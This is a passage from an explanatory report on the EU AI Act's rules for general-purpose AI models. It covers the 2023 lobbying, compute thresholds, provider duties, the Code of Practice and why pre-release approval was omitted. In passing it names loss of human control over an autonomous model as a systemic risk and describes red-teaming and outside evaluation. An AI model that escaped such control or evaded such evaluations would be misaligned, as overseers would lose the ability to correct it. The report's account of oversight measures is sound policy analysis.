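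O had been France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022 and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. PYMNTS reported that a French senator, Catherine Morin-Desailly, accused him and Mistral of trying to weaken the law. Neither account identifies a meeting that broke the restriction. TechCrunch reported that Mistral denied lobbying to block regulation.

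Critics also accused O of changing sides, because as a minister in 2022 he had said that Europe needed more regulation. He told the inquiry that his views had not changed at all. The two statements are compatible, since his general call for regulation did not mention duties for models.

Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the economics minister, Robert Habeck. In August Andrulis attended a retreat of the whole German cabinet. The company's lobbying papers and the governments' joint paper both argued for regulating applications rather than models.

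Such meetings and similar wording make influence very likely, but do not show how much the companies changed the governments' minds. Both countries wanted an AI industry of their own anyway. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, noted that Aleph Alpha also had money from SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies. American companies were making similar arguments at the same time. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in November 2023 that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with companies or trade associations.

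A more serious allegation is that Mistral acted as a front for Microsoft. In February 2024 the two companies announced a partnership and a €15 million investment. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Microsoft had used Mistral for hidden lobbying. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) quotes Microsoft's president as saying the talks had taken "some months of work", so they overlapped with Mistral's campaign.

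The overlap gave Mistral a possible conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that Microsoft directed the campaign. The two companies' known positions also differed. Microsoft had accepted rules for the most capable models in October, while Mensch objected to regulating foundation models at all.

### The replies from Parliament and researchers

Parliament refused to drop the subject. Axel Voss, a conservative German member, wrote that Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which Parliament was already asking for. His position mattered because he had earlier opposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk by default.

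Each side could now prevent a deal. France, Germany and Italy have almost half of the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the law in the Council. Table.Media's *AI Act: MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023) reported that on 20 November the Presidency thanked them for their contribution and promised to keep looking for an agreement. The technical meeting of 27 November made no progress either.

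Researchers and campaigners wrote several letters. On 26 November Atomium, an organisation that promotes science and democracy, warned the leaders of the three countries that companies regulating themselves might put profit before public safety. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) described that letter and a survey for ControlAI in which more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models. On 28 November AI experts told the German government that people would see a weakened or failed Act as a "historic failure" if it left these models out.

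In another letter, signatories including researchers, think tanks and civil society groups backed the Spanish Presidency directly and called its proposal a balanced refinement of Parliament's position, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023). The Future of Life Institute argued that voluntary codes would not work because companies could leave them, as the social network X had left the EU's code on disinformation. It added that model cards had existed since 2019 and contained only what developers chose to write about themselves.

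Stanford CRFM supported the Spanish approach and also proposed two tiers, but wanted the upper one to depend on a model's demonstrated effect on society rather than on compute. The AI Office would set the threshold, using measures such as the number of paying customers or the number of high-risk applications built on the model. Developers in the upper tier would report the results of their own red-teaming to the Office and open their models to approved outside auditors.

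The centre presented this as a possible compromise rather than its ideal law. It also wanted every commercial foundation model listed in a public EU register. To keep costs low, developers would register by filling in a digital form, "with no subsequent approvals".

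## What the final text requires of the largest models

Negotiators settled the compute threshold in the last days of the talks. The *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft of 6 December, already contains 10^25 FLOP, eight days after the Spanish Presidency proposed 10^26.

### Two routes into the stricter class

Having "high-impact capabilities" is one of two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In principle, they are assessed with technical tools and benchmarks, but in practice the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

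The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the class, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in *Annex XIII*. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute or cost of training, the kinds of input and output the model handles, test results, and the number of users. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore enter the class if it performed as well as the leading models and thousands of European businesses relied on it.

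The Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on a model.

In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the European Commission explains that the threshold follows the state of the art because the most advanced models may pose new risks by going beyond what earlier models could do. Its examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of a model that acts on its own. The Commission adds that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for instance because they reach many people or because other software extends what they can do. The second route exists for such models.

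This is a reason to set the threshold near the top of the market, but it does not show that danger begins at 10^25 operations. When the negotiators agreed on the figure, it covered GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models.

### From notification to reassessment

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

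The Presidency's November draft had left it unclear whether a company had to notify before release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) clarify that it must. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier sections, knows on 1 January that training its model will take about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission by 15 January, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it made the estimate.

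With the notification, Halden may argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so Halden, at five times that figure, would have a harder case to make than a company at 1.1 × 10^25.

A company cannot get its model out of the stricter class by pointing to safety measures. If Halden installs filters that block questions about viruses, the filters count towards its duty to reduce risk but do not change the model's class. Otherwise a company could avoid supervision of its safeguards by promising to have them.

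The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision and let the provider respond. The guidelines set no deadline, and the provider's extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

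Article 52 also lets a provider ask the Commission to reassess a model designated using the Annex XIII criteria. The provider can ask after six months, if it has detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes.

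These decisions determine which duties apply to a model, but none of them permits or forbids its release. If the Commission rejects Halden's arguments, Halden can still put the model on the market the same day, provided it meets the duties for the stricter class. If the Commission never answers, the model stays in that class and Halden can still sell it.

### The duties of each class

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

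- Keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightholders who have reserved their works from data mining.
- Publish a summary of the training data.

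A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market.

Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the two documentation duties and the requirement to appoint a representative. The copyright duties still apply, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's design and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users.

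Providers of models with systemic risk have all the duties in Article 53, even if the model is open source, and four more under Article 55:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures.
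- Protect the model and the computers that hold it against attackers.

The duty to evaluate is stricter than in the text of 28 November 2023, where adversarial testing was only a topic for the technical documentation. Article 55 of the final text requires providers to conduct and document these tests, but does not require outsiders to carry them out. It also sets no maximum level of risk.

These duties apply throughout a model's life, which the Commission treats as beginning with the main pre-training run and including every later version the provider makes. Halden therefore has to keep assessing its model's risks during training and after each update, but an update does not count as a new model.

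### The Commission's guidelines in numbers

The July 2025 guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

#### The lower limit of 10^23

As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. An earlier draft set the figure at 10^22, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission raised it because its examples of smaller models came from universities and other non-commercial groups, which it did not think the Act should cover.

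Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 2 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^9) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

It is probably a general-purpose model, so the duties in Article 53 apply. If the company uses the same compute to train a model that can only turn speech into text, that model passes the numerical test but is not general-purpose, because it does just one job. The guidelines give similar examples of models that enlarge pictures or compose songs.

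#### What to count

For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it uses the broader total described earlier, which includes compute used to generate artificial training data. A model's class can depend on this difference.

Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 0.9 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and 0.8 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data that it keeps private. Its total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold. It also used 2 × 10^24 on failed experiments and 0.2 × 10^24 on safety tests, but neither counts toward the total.

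If the company made the artificial data publicly accessible, it could leave out the compute used to generate it. The total would then fall to 9.4 × 10^24, below the threshold, even though the model would be the same. The Commission makes this exception because it may be impossible to tell such data apart from other public data. This is practical, but it gives a company near the threshold an easy way to get under it.

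#### The one-third rule

Many European companies adapt models that others have trained. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that small modifications should not bring an undue burden. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

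An insurer might fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, on a further billion tokens of its own documents:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP
- The insurer's fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10^9) = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP

The insurer would have to use 5,000 times as much compute to become a provider. Even then, its duties would cover only the modification. It would, for example, add its own data to the existing documentation. A company that passes the one-third mark when modifying a systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

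The rule has odd results for the largest models. A third of the compute for Halden's model is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute to modify it than the Act's threshold for a new model and still not become a provider. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Compute is also a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model, as the experiment with school mathematics described earlier showed. The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative", and its test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It could therefore treat a dangerous modification as a new model even if it took little compute, although companies will probably rely on the one-third figure.

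### Hacker's criticism of the basic class

Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, called the minimum standards for all models "extremely toothless". Philipp Hacker, a professor of law and digital ethics at the European University Viadrina in Germany, wrote this on 10 December, just after the political agreement. He welcomed the deal overall and thought the duties for the top class were fairly comprehensive but applied to too few models.

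He wanted every provider to protect its model against attackers, red-team it and run a system to prevent illegal output. Parliament's Article 28b had included the first two in some form. His main argument was that putting the duty on the developer is cheapest, because the developer can fix a fault in the model once, whereas a thousand companies building on the model would each have to deal with it separately.

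Hacker also wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, which he expected to cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, the models behind the popular chatbots of 2023. He cited a study by The Future Society that put the cost of compliance for models of that size at roughly 1% of total development costs. He also recommended banning the publication of weights for capable models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. This would have been stricter than prior approval, since a company could not have published the weights even if the model had good test results.

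The best reply is that a lower threshold, like the same figure in Bas's proposal, would soon have put the top class's duties on many small developers, because so many can afford that much compute. A share of 1% is also an uncertain guide for small developers, because some compliance costs, such as legal advice, do not shrink with the model. The Commission can already designate a smaller model if it proves unusually capable or influential, and the rules for high-risk uses apply to products whatever the size of the model inside them.

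This reply does not answer his point about security. Designation helps only after the Commission has noticed a model, and a company building on a small model may still be unable to repair a flaw in it. The EU could have required providers to do basic testing and security work on every commercial model without moving the threshold. It chose to spare smaller providers that expense, and the companies that build on their models bear more of the risk.

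### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, and the chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter's text.

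#### The framework

A company that signs the chapter has to write a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce the risks of its models. The framework must cover at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- humans losing control of a model

For each risk, the company defines measurable levels based on what a model can do and describes the safeguards needed at each level. It then decides which risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to reveal an ability.

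The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must also state who inside the company is responsible for managing risk. The Commission published a detailed report on this subject, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, in October 2026.

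The chapter forbids a company to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the company judges this by its own criteria. It can change those criteria if it records and explains the change and sends the new version to the AI Office.

#### The model report

Before releasing a model, the company must write a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, describes the tests and safeguards, and includes at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. The examples let officials see what the model wrote, not just its score.

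The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can deliver the report up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company quickly supplies an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The company does not have to wait for an answer before release, and the Office may not have read the report by then.

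The company must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months. If a change to a model undermines the company's earlier case that the model is safe, the company must repeat the assessment before releasing the change.

#### Evaluation by outsiders

The chapter requires both the company's own staff and independent outside experts to evaluate a model. The outside experts must not depend financially on the company, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because filters can hide what a model is able to do. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

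A company can skip outside evaluation of a risk in two cases. The first is when the model is as safe as one the company has already assessed, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared. The second is when the company started looking for evaluators early and found nobody qualified, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

Outside experts test the largest models, and any reports they make available go to the AI Office. This brings back much of the Presidency's plan of October 2023, but the company chooses the experts itself and does not have to take them from an official register. The testing requirement comes from a voluntary code, so a company that does not sign can try to meet its legal duties in another way.

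After release, the company must also give independent researchers free access to the model for testing, and may not punish researchers who follow certain rules for publishing their findings. If its model is involved in a serious incident, the company must report it within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

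#### Halden under the Code

If Halden signs the chapter and notifies the Commission on 15 January, Halden must approve its framework by 12 February and send it to the AI Office within a week of approving it. It can start training on 1 February without anyone's permission.

In May, outside evaluators get dangerous help with a virus in 30 of 1,000 attempts. Halden compares this result with the limit in its own criteria. If the limit is 10, Halden has to improve the model before release. If it is 50, Halden can release the model on 1 June and send the full report by about 22 June. In the earlier example of prior approval, the authority set the limit at 10 and Halden waited until 30 July.

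#### Changes between drafts, and who signed

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten. The Code did not necessarily become weaker, since a single commitment can contain several demanding measures. The third draft left out key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for checking whether a company keeps its promises, and said the final version would omit them too. Its drafters tightened the reporting commitments instead. Officials therefore have more to read but no common minimum standard for comparing companies.

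CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", but expected a real improvement in safety only if many companies adopted the Code.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the AI Act's GPAI Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Mistral signed even though its head had argued in 2023 against regulating models at all. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines*. In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety work matches the Code (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

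A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. The Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests in August 2026.

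### Proposals and results

| Issue | Proposals in 2023 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^24 FLOP (Bas); 10^26 (Presidency, November) | 10^25, as a presumption that the provider can contest |
| Number of users | 10,000 business users in the EU would put a model in the stricter class (Presidency, November) | One of several criteria for designation |
| Duties for all models | Testing, risk reduction and security (Parliament); model cards and codes of conduct (France, Germany and Italy) | Documentation, copyright policy and a summary of training data, with a partial exception for open-source models |
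| Testing of the largest models | Outside red-teaming before release (Presidency, October) | The Act requires adversarial testing; the Code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Choice of outside testers | From a register kept by the AI Office (Presidency, October) | The provider chooses and explains its choice |
| Reporting to the AI Office | Outside test results for very capable models (Presidency, October) | Under the Code, a full report by the day of release or up to 15 business days later |
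| Acceptable risk | A level "reasonably judged to be acceptable", without naming a judge (Bas) | Under the Code, the provider decides by its own criteria |
| Approval before release | No proposal from an EU institution | No requirement |

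## Why approval before release was left out

The negotiating texts of 2023 contain no debate about whether an authority should approve large models before release, and no reason for leaving approval out. Six explanations are plausible, some based on documents or on what participants said and others inferred from the order of events.

### No institution asked for it

For the Act to require approval before release, one of the three negotiating institutions had to push for it. Parliament was the most likely to do so because it wanted the strictest duties for these models. For *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*, Fleming-Jones (2023) interviewed Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, just before the October trilogue. Tudorache wanted "stringent obligations" for the most powerful models, and he expected the talks to narrow the range of models covered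 without lightening the duties. But those duties, set out in Article 28b, let providers judge their own compliance.

Lawmakers knew that people outside the institutions wanted stronger measures. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Commission's 2021 proposal, includes the open letter of March 2023 in his history of the law (*EU AI Act*, lecture slides, 2025). The letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Yet even outsiders who wanted stricter EU rules, such as Bas and Stanford CRFM, did not ask for approval before release in the proposals they wrote for the negotiators.

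The documents support this explanation well, though trilogues are private and someone may have raised the idea without it being recorded. But the explanation is shallow, because the negotiators added a compute threshold that neither Parliament nor the Council had in its opening position. CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, complained in November that they were introducing new provisions too late to consult people or gather evidence. They could have added approval the same way, and this explanation doesn't tell us why nobody seems to have tried.

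### The habits of product-safety law

Mazzini describes the Commission's original proposal as "99% product legislation". Under that kind of law, most makers check their own products and authorities step in afterwards. Officials who start from this pattern will naturally ask what a provider must do before selling a model, rather than whose permission it needs.

The pattern is clear in the documents, but its influence on the negotiators is an inference. The Act also contains a rule that shows they were familiar with the idea of requiring approval.

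#### Approval for tests on the public

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Tests in real-world conditions are an exception, because they can affect people who never chose to try an unfinished product. An example is a company trying a CV sorter on real job applicants before it has shown that the software meets the Act's requirements.

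The rule became stricter during the negotiations. The Spanish Presidency's draft, in the Council of the European Union's note of 17 October, replaced the authority's right to object with a requirement of approval, though 45 days of silence would count as consent. The draft also cut the maximum length of a test from twelve months to six, but the company could extend it by another six if it notified the authority and explained why. Authorities could inspect tests unannounced.

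The final rule keeps the approval but shortens the period to 30 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. In 2026 the EU extended the rule to AI covered by some of its product-safety laws. For products covered by another group of these laws, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* lets member states permit such tests under their own frameworks.

In its October note, the Presidency said it considered the extra safeguards necessary to reach an agreement with Parliament. It proposed official approval for trying out a CV sorter, but not for releasing the most capable models in the world. It also suggested a judge's decision as a possible safeguard for live face recognition by police in public places.

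This weakens the claim that the tradition of product law ruled approval out, but does not refute it. A company testing its CV sorter has not yet completed the usual conformity assessment, so the authority's approval makes up for the missing check. Once the company has done the assessment, it can sell the same software without anyone's approval. Approval is therefore an exception for cases where the assessment has not yet been done.

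That reasoning could have supported approval for large models too, since nobody had yet written the standards a provider could check one against. But approving a model is much harder than approving a test. An authority that approves a test reviews a plan for a known system, a fixed period and a limited group of people. The October draft also required that it be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An authority approving a general-purpose model would have to consider millions of users and uses that nobody has thought of yet.

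#### Whether the rules for models broke the pattern

Mazzini sees the move from regulating applications to regulating models as one way the Act grew beyond its original design. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, by contrast, finds no substantial departure from a risk-based approach. It compares the two tiers to the Digital Services Act, which gives all online platforms some duties and the largest ones more.

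The disagreement matters little for approval, because the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to get permission to operate either. Whichever of the two laws the negotiators had in mind, it gave them a model for duties and supervision but not for licensing.

### No accepted tests

An authority that refuses to approve a model needs a defensible reason. In the October note, the Presidency wrote that there were no tools yet for predicting or measuring the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that knowledge of their systemic risks was still evolving. It therefore wanted the AI Office to set up a forum where providers would discuss good practice and write a voluntary code.

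*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes one of the more thorough evaluation projects of the time, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). HELM scored models on accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. None of these scores shows whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The project also faced high costs and had limited access to data.

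The final Act's wording has the same gap. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" serves more as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models than as a concrete threshold for intervention. The law does not define what level of risk is too high, so an official could hardly reject an application because a model exceeded it.

The documents give good evidence that the tests were missing, but the claim that this kept approval out of the law is an inference. The Presidency cited the lack of tools as a reason for using compute, not as a reason against approval. It also wanted outside experts to red-team the largest models before release, even though their methods were immature. And an authority could have started with simpler grounds for refusal, such as a missing risk assessment or poor protection against theft. The lack of tests explains very well why nobody proposed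 a pass mark, but less well why nobody proposed that companies wait for an official to read their results.

### No authority to make the decision

The AI Office was still a plan when negotiators were discussing its powers. Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023), published on the day the last trilogue began, described the Office as a possibility. The Presidency expected the Office to be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on foundation models, so its staff would have had no similar body's experience to learn from.

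Qualified people were also scarce. Sickinghe's *AI Act in progress* reports on a 2024 interview with Kai Zenner, who advised the conservative member of Parliament Axel Voss during the negotiations. Zenner warned that a shortage of experts and money could make the Act fail.

But a law can create an authority and postpone the duties until the authority is ready, as the EU did for general-purpose models, whose rules began to apply about 20 months after the political agreement. The Presidency also wanted to let the future Office suspend models, which takes much of the same expertise as refusing them. Approving every large model would have meant more regular work than suspending a few, although only a handful of models were large enough to need approval. None of the negotiators quoted here gives the missing authority as a reason for leaving out approval, so this explanation is entirely an inference.

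### Room for European developers

France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in a joint paper. This badly damaged the talks, according to participants. Zenner, quoted in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, said he would have put the chance of success at "maybe 0% or 10%" when Parliament's team left the room on 10 November. Five days later he put it at 50%. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Europe Advances its AI Act*, also thought the Act had come very close to failing.

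A government that fought against compulsory testing would also have fought against licences. In its statement on the December deal, the European Commission (2023) presented the rules for the largest models as carefully calibrated "to avoid excessive burden".

The dates are the main problem with this explanation. Neither Parliament's June text nor the Presidency's plan of 17 October had an approval step. The three governments circulated their paper a month later, so their paper cannot be why the step was missing. But they may have influenced the draft earlier. According to the October note, the Presidency consulted the governments between 4 and 12 October and had dealt with all the concerns they expressed. An approval power could have been dropped at that stage, but no document shows that it was.

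Participants disagree about how much the campaign for European developers achieved. After Microsoft and Mistral announced their partnership in February 2024, Parliament's other lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, said it had been right not to water down the ambition for models with systemic risk. He called the lobbying by companies like Mistral "legitimate but strong", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member who had worked closely on the Act, said the argument about "European champions" had almost brought the law down and seemed to have been a front for lobbying by American-influenced tech companies. A French official denied that the government had known about the deal beforehand, according to The Star's *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024).

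Benifei is right if one compares the final Act with the governments' paper, which had no sanctions at first. But the Act is less ambitious than the Presidency's October plan, because it dropped the requirement that companies let vetted outsiders test their largest models before release.

Mazzini remembers the law's development differently. In his account, which Spence presents in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, the risk that companies might leave Europe came up only in passing, and most of those involved believed that people would be more willing to use AI they could trust. This is weak evidence against the governments' influence, because companies that stay in Europe can still lose to American rivals, which is what France and Germany feared.

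### A late subject and an election deadline

The negotiators had little time because voters would elect a new Parliament in June 2024 and a new Commission would follow. Agence Europe's *Despite "major battles" ahead, Dragoș Tudorache stresses need to complete future inter-institutional negotiations* shows that in May 2023 Tudorache was already pressing for a deal before the term ended. In November he described 6 December as "the last date". Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who chaired the talks for the Council, said on the day before the final trilogue that the important thing was to reach a political agreement.

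Later accounts agree that the Act was rushed. In a 2025 newspaper interview quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Mazzini spoke of "enormous time pressure" after the launch of ChatGPT and said everyone was keen to pass a law fast. Zenner told Sickinghe that there had not been enough time to discuss copyright and deepfakes in depth. He summed up the motive as "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law" in GZERO Media's *Europe’s AI Act*.

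Mazzini and Zenner view the unfinished result differently. Zenner told Sickinghe that there would never be a final text, because guidelines, codes and later legal measures would keep changing it. He accepted this as part of a flexible framework, though he worried about the number of authorities involved. Mazzini considers the vagueness a serious defect. In TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act*, he says regulators should provide clear rules and not "create ambiguity that preserves power for themselves".

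Mazzini is not neutral, because by 2025 he doubted whether anyone should regulate AI as a technology at all, and his claim that the chapter on general-purpose models was rushed fits that view. He also overstates the effect of ChatGPT when he says the chapter would never have existed without it, though Tudorache is right that the Council's earlier rules did not cover the underlying models. But what negotiators said in 2023 matches his account of the time pressure.

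Haste could well have worked against requiring approval before release. A licensing law has to set a standard for approval, a deadline for the authority to decide, a rule for what happens if it doesn't respond, and a way to appeal, whereas the negotiators could leave the details of a duty to "assess risks" for later.

But haste also led lawmakers to add rules they might otherwise have left for another law, so it does not explain why they chose to impose duties rather than require approval before release. Parliament had already made that choice in June, six months before the final trilogue.

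When the EU reopened the Act in 2026, it widened the approval rule for real-world tests but still did not require approval for models. This is only limited evidence about why approval was left out, because the reform was meant to simplify the law and had its own deadline. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, lawmakers planned the reform backwards from 2 August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

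### How much each explanation accounts for

One way to rank the explanations is to imagine the negotiations without each factor in turn and ask whether approval before release would have had a real chance of being adopted.

| Rank | Explanation | What it rests on | Without this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No institution asked for approval | Documents | Negotiators would at least have had to discuss it |
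| 2 | The Act follows product-safety law | Documents for the pattern; inference for its influence | Drafters might have considered permission from the start |
| 3 | Three governments wanted to protect European developers | Documents and participants' accounts | Outside testing might have survived, but the October plan had no approval step either |
| 4 | There were no accepted tests | A document for the lack of tests; inference for its influence | Someone could have proposed a standard for refusing a model |
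| 5 | The subject came late and elections were near | Participants' accounts | Negotiators could have designed a licensing system, if they had wanted one |
| 6 | The authority did not exist | Documents for the fact; inference for its influence | Very little, since the Act created the AI Office anyway |

The lack of a sponsor ranks first because the evidence for it is the most direct and because it was enough on its own to keep approval out. The habits of product-safety law rank above the three governments mainly because their influence came earlier. Parliament was free to ask for anything when it wrote its text in the spring of 2023, and it still relied on the provider's own assessment. The governments then made it almost impossible to add approval in November or December.

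The lack of tests and the lack of time are hard to separate. Participants talk much more about time, but they use it to explain why the rules are vague or incomplete, and none of them says that an approval power was dropped for lack of time. A few more months would not have produced reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, so the lack of tests ranks slightly higher as a reason.

New documents could change this order. If a paper from early October 2023 showed that a government had objected to an approval power, the three governments would move to the top of it, and the claim that no institution had asked for such a power would probably be wrong.

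### Why the threshold survived

The compute threshold was also new, technically doubtful and added late. Mazzini told Samila, in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, that the negotiators had to decide "very quickly" how to separate the two tiers of models, and that compute was "the only somewhat clear criterion". He and his colleagues understood it to reflect both the amount of training data and the number of parameters. The American executive order of October 2023 was a key influence on their thinking.

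So the negotiators could borrow a measure that the United States had just adopted. The American order required reports rather than permission, and the negotiators had no comparable Western example of a licence for AI models.

A threshold is also easy to bargain over. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the figures under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 100,000, and negotiators could adjust the figure within that range until enough of them agreed. An approval requirement is less adjustable, although lawmakers can soften it by treating a regulator's silence as consent, as they did in the rule on real-world tests.

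The size threshold was easier to accept because it creates a presumption that a company can contest. Similarly, under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's existing competition law for the largest online companies, a company that meets the thresholds can argue that it is not a "gatekeeper", the law's term for a platform that other businesses depend on. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform has to go to court to challenge its classification. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests that negotiators included the right to contest the presumption because they knew so little about the risks specific to these models.

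Both sides got something from the final Act. According to Taylor Wessing, the Council had wanted the Commission to define the most powerful models within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself. The Act sets a numerical threshold, as Parliament wanted, but the Commission can change it. Parliament also got binding duties for the largest models. The governments that worried about their own developers got a tiered approach with a separate, stricter class, which Taylor Wessing expected to affect mainly companies from outside Europe.

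Ho Chih-hsing, a Taiwanese legal scholar quoted by TVBS News, asks what justifies a rule that covers GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5. The negotiators had no very good answer, but they didn't need one because the threshold only determined which companies had to do more testing and reporting. If it had determined which companies needed permission to sell, each of them would have had a strong reason to challenge the threshold in court.

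## What the Commission can do without a power of approval

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, require changes and impose fines. It uses these powers through its AI Office. Because a provider can release a model without the Commission's approval, the Office has to notice a problem and collect the evidence itself.

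### From a question to a fine

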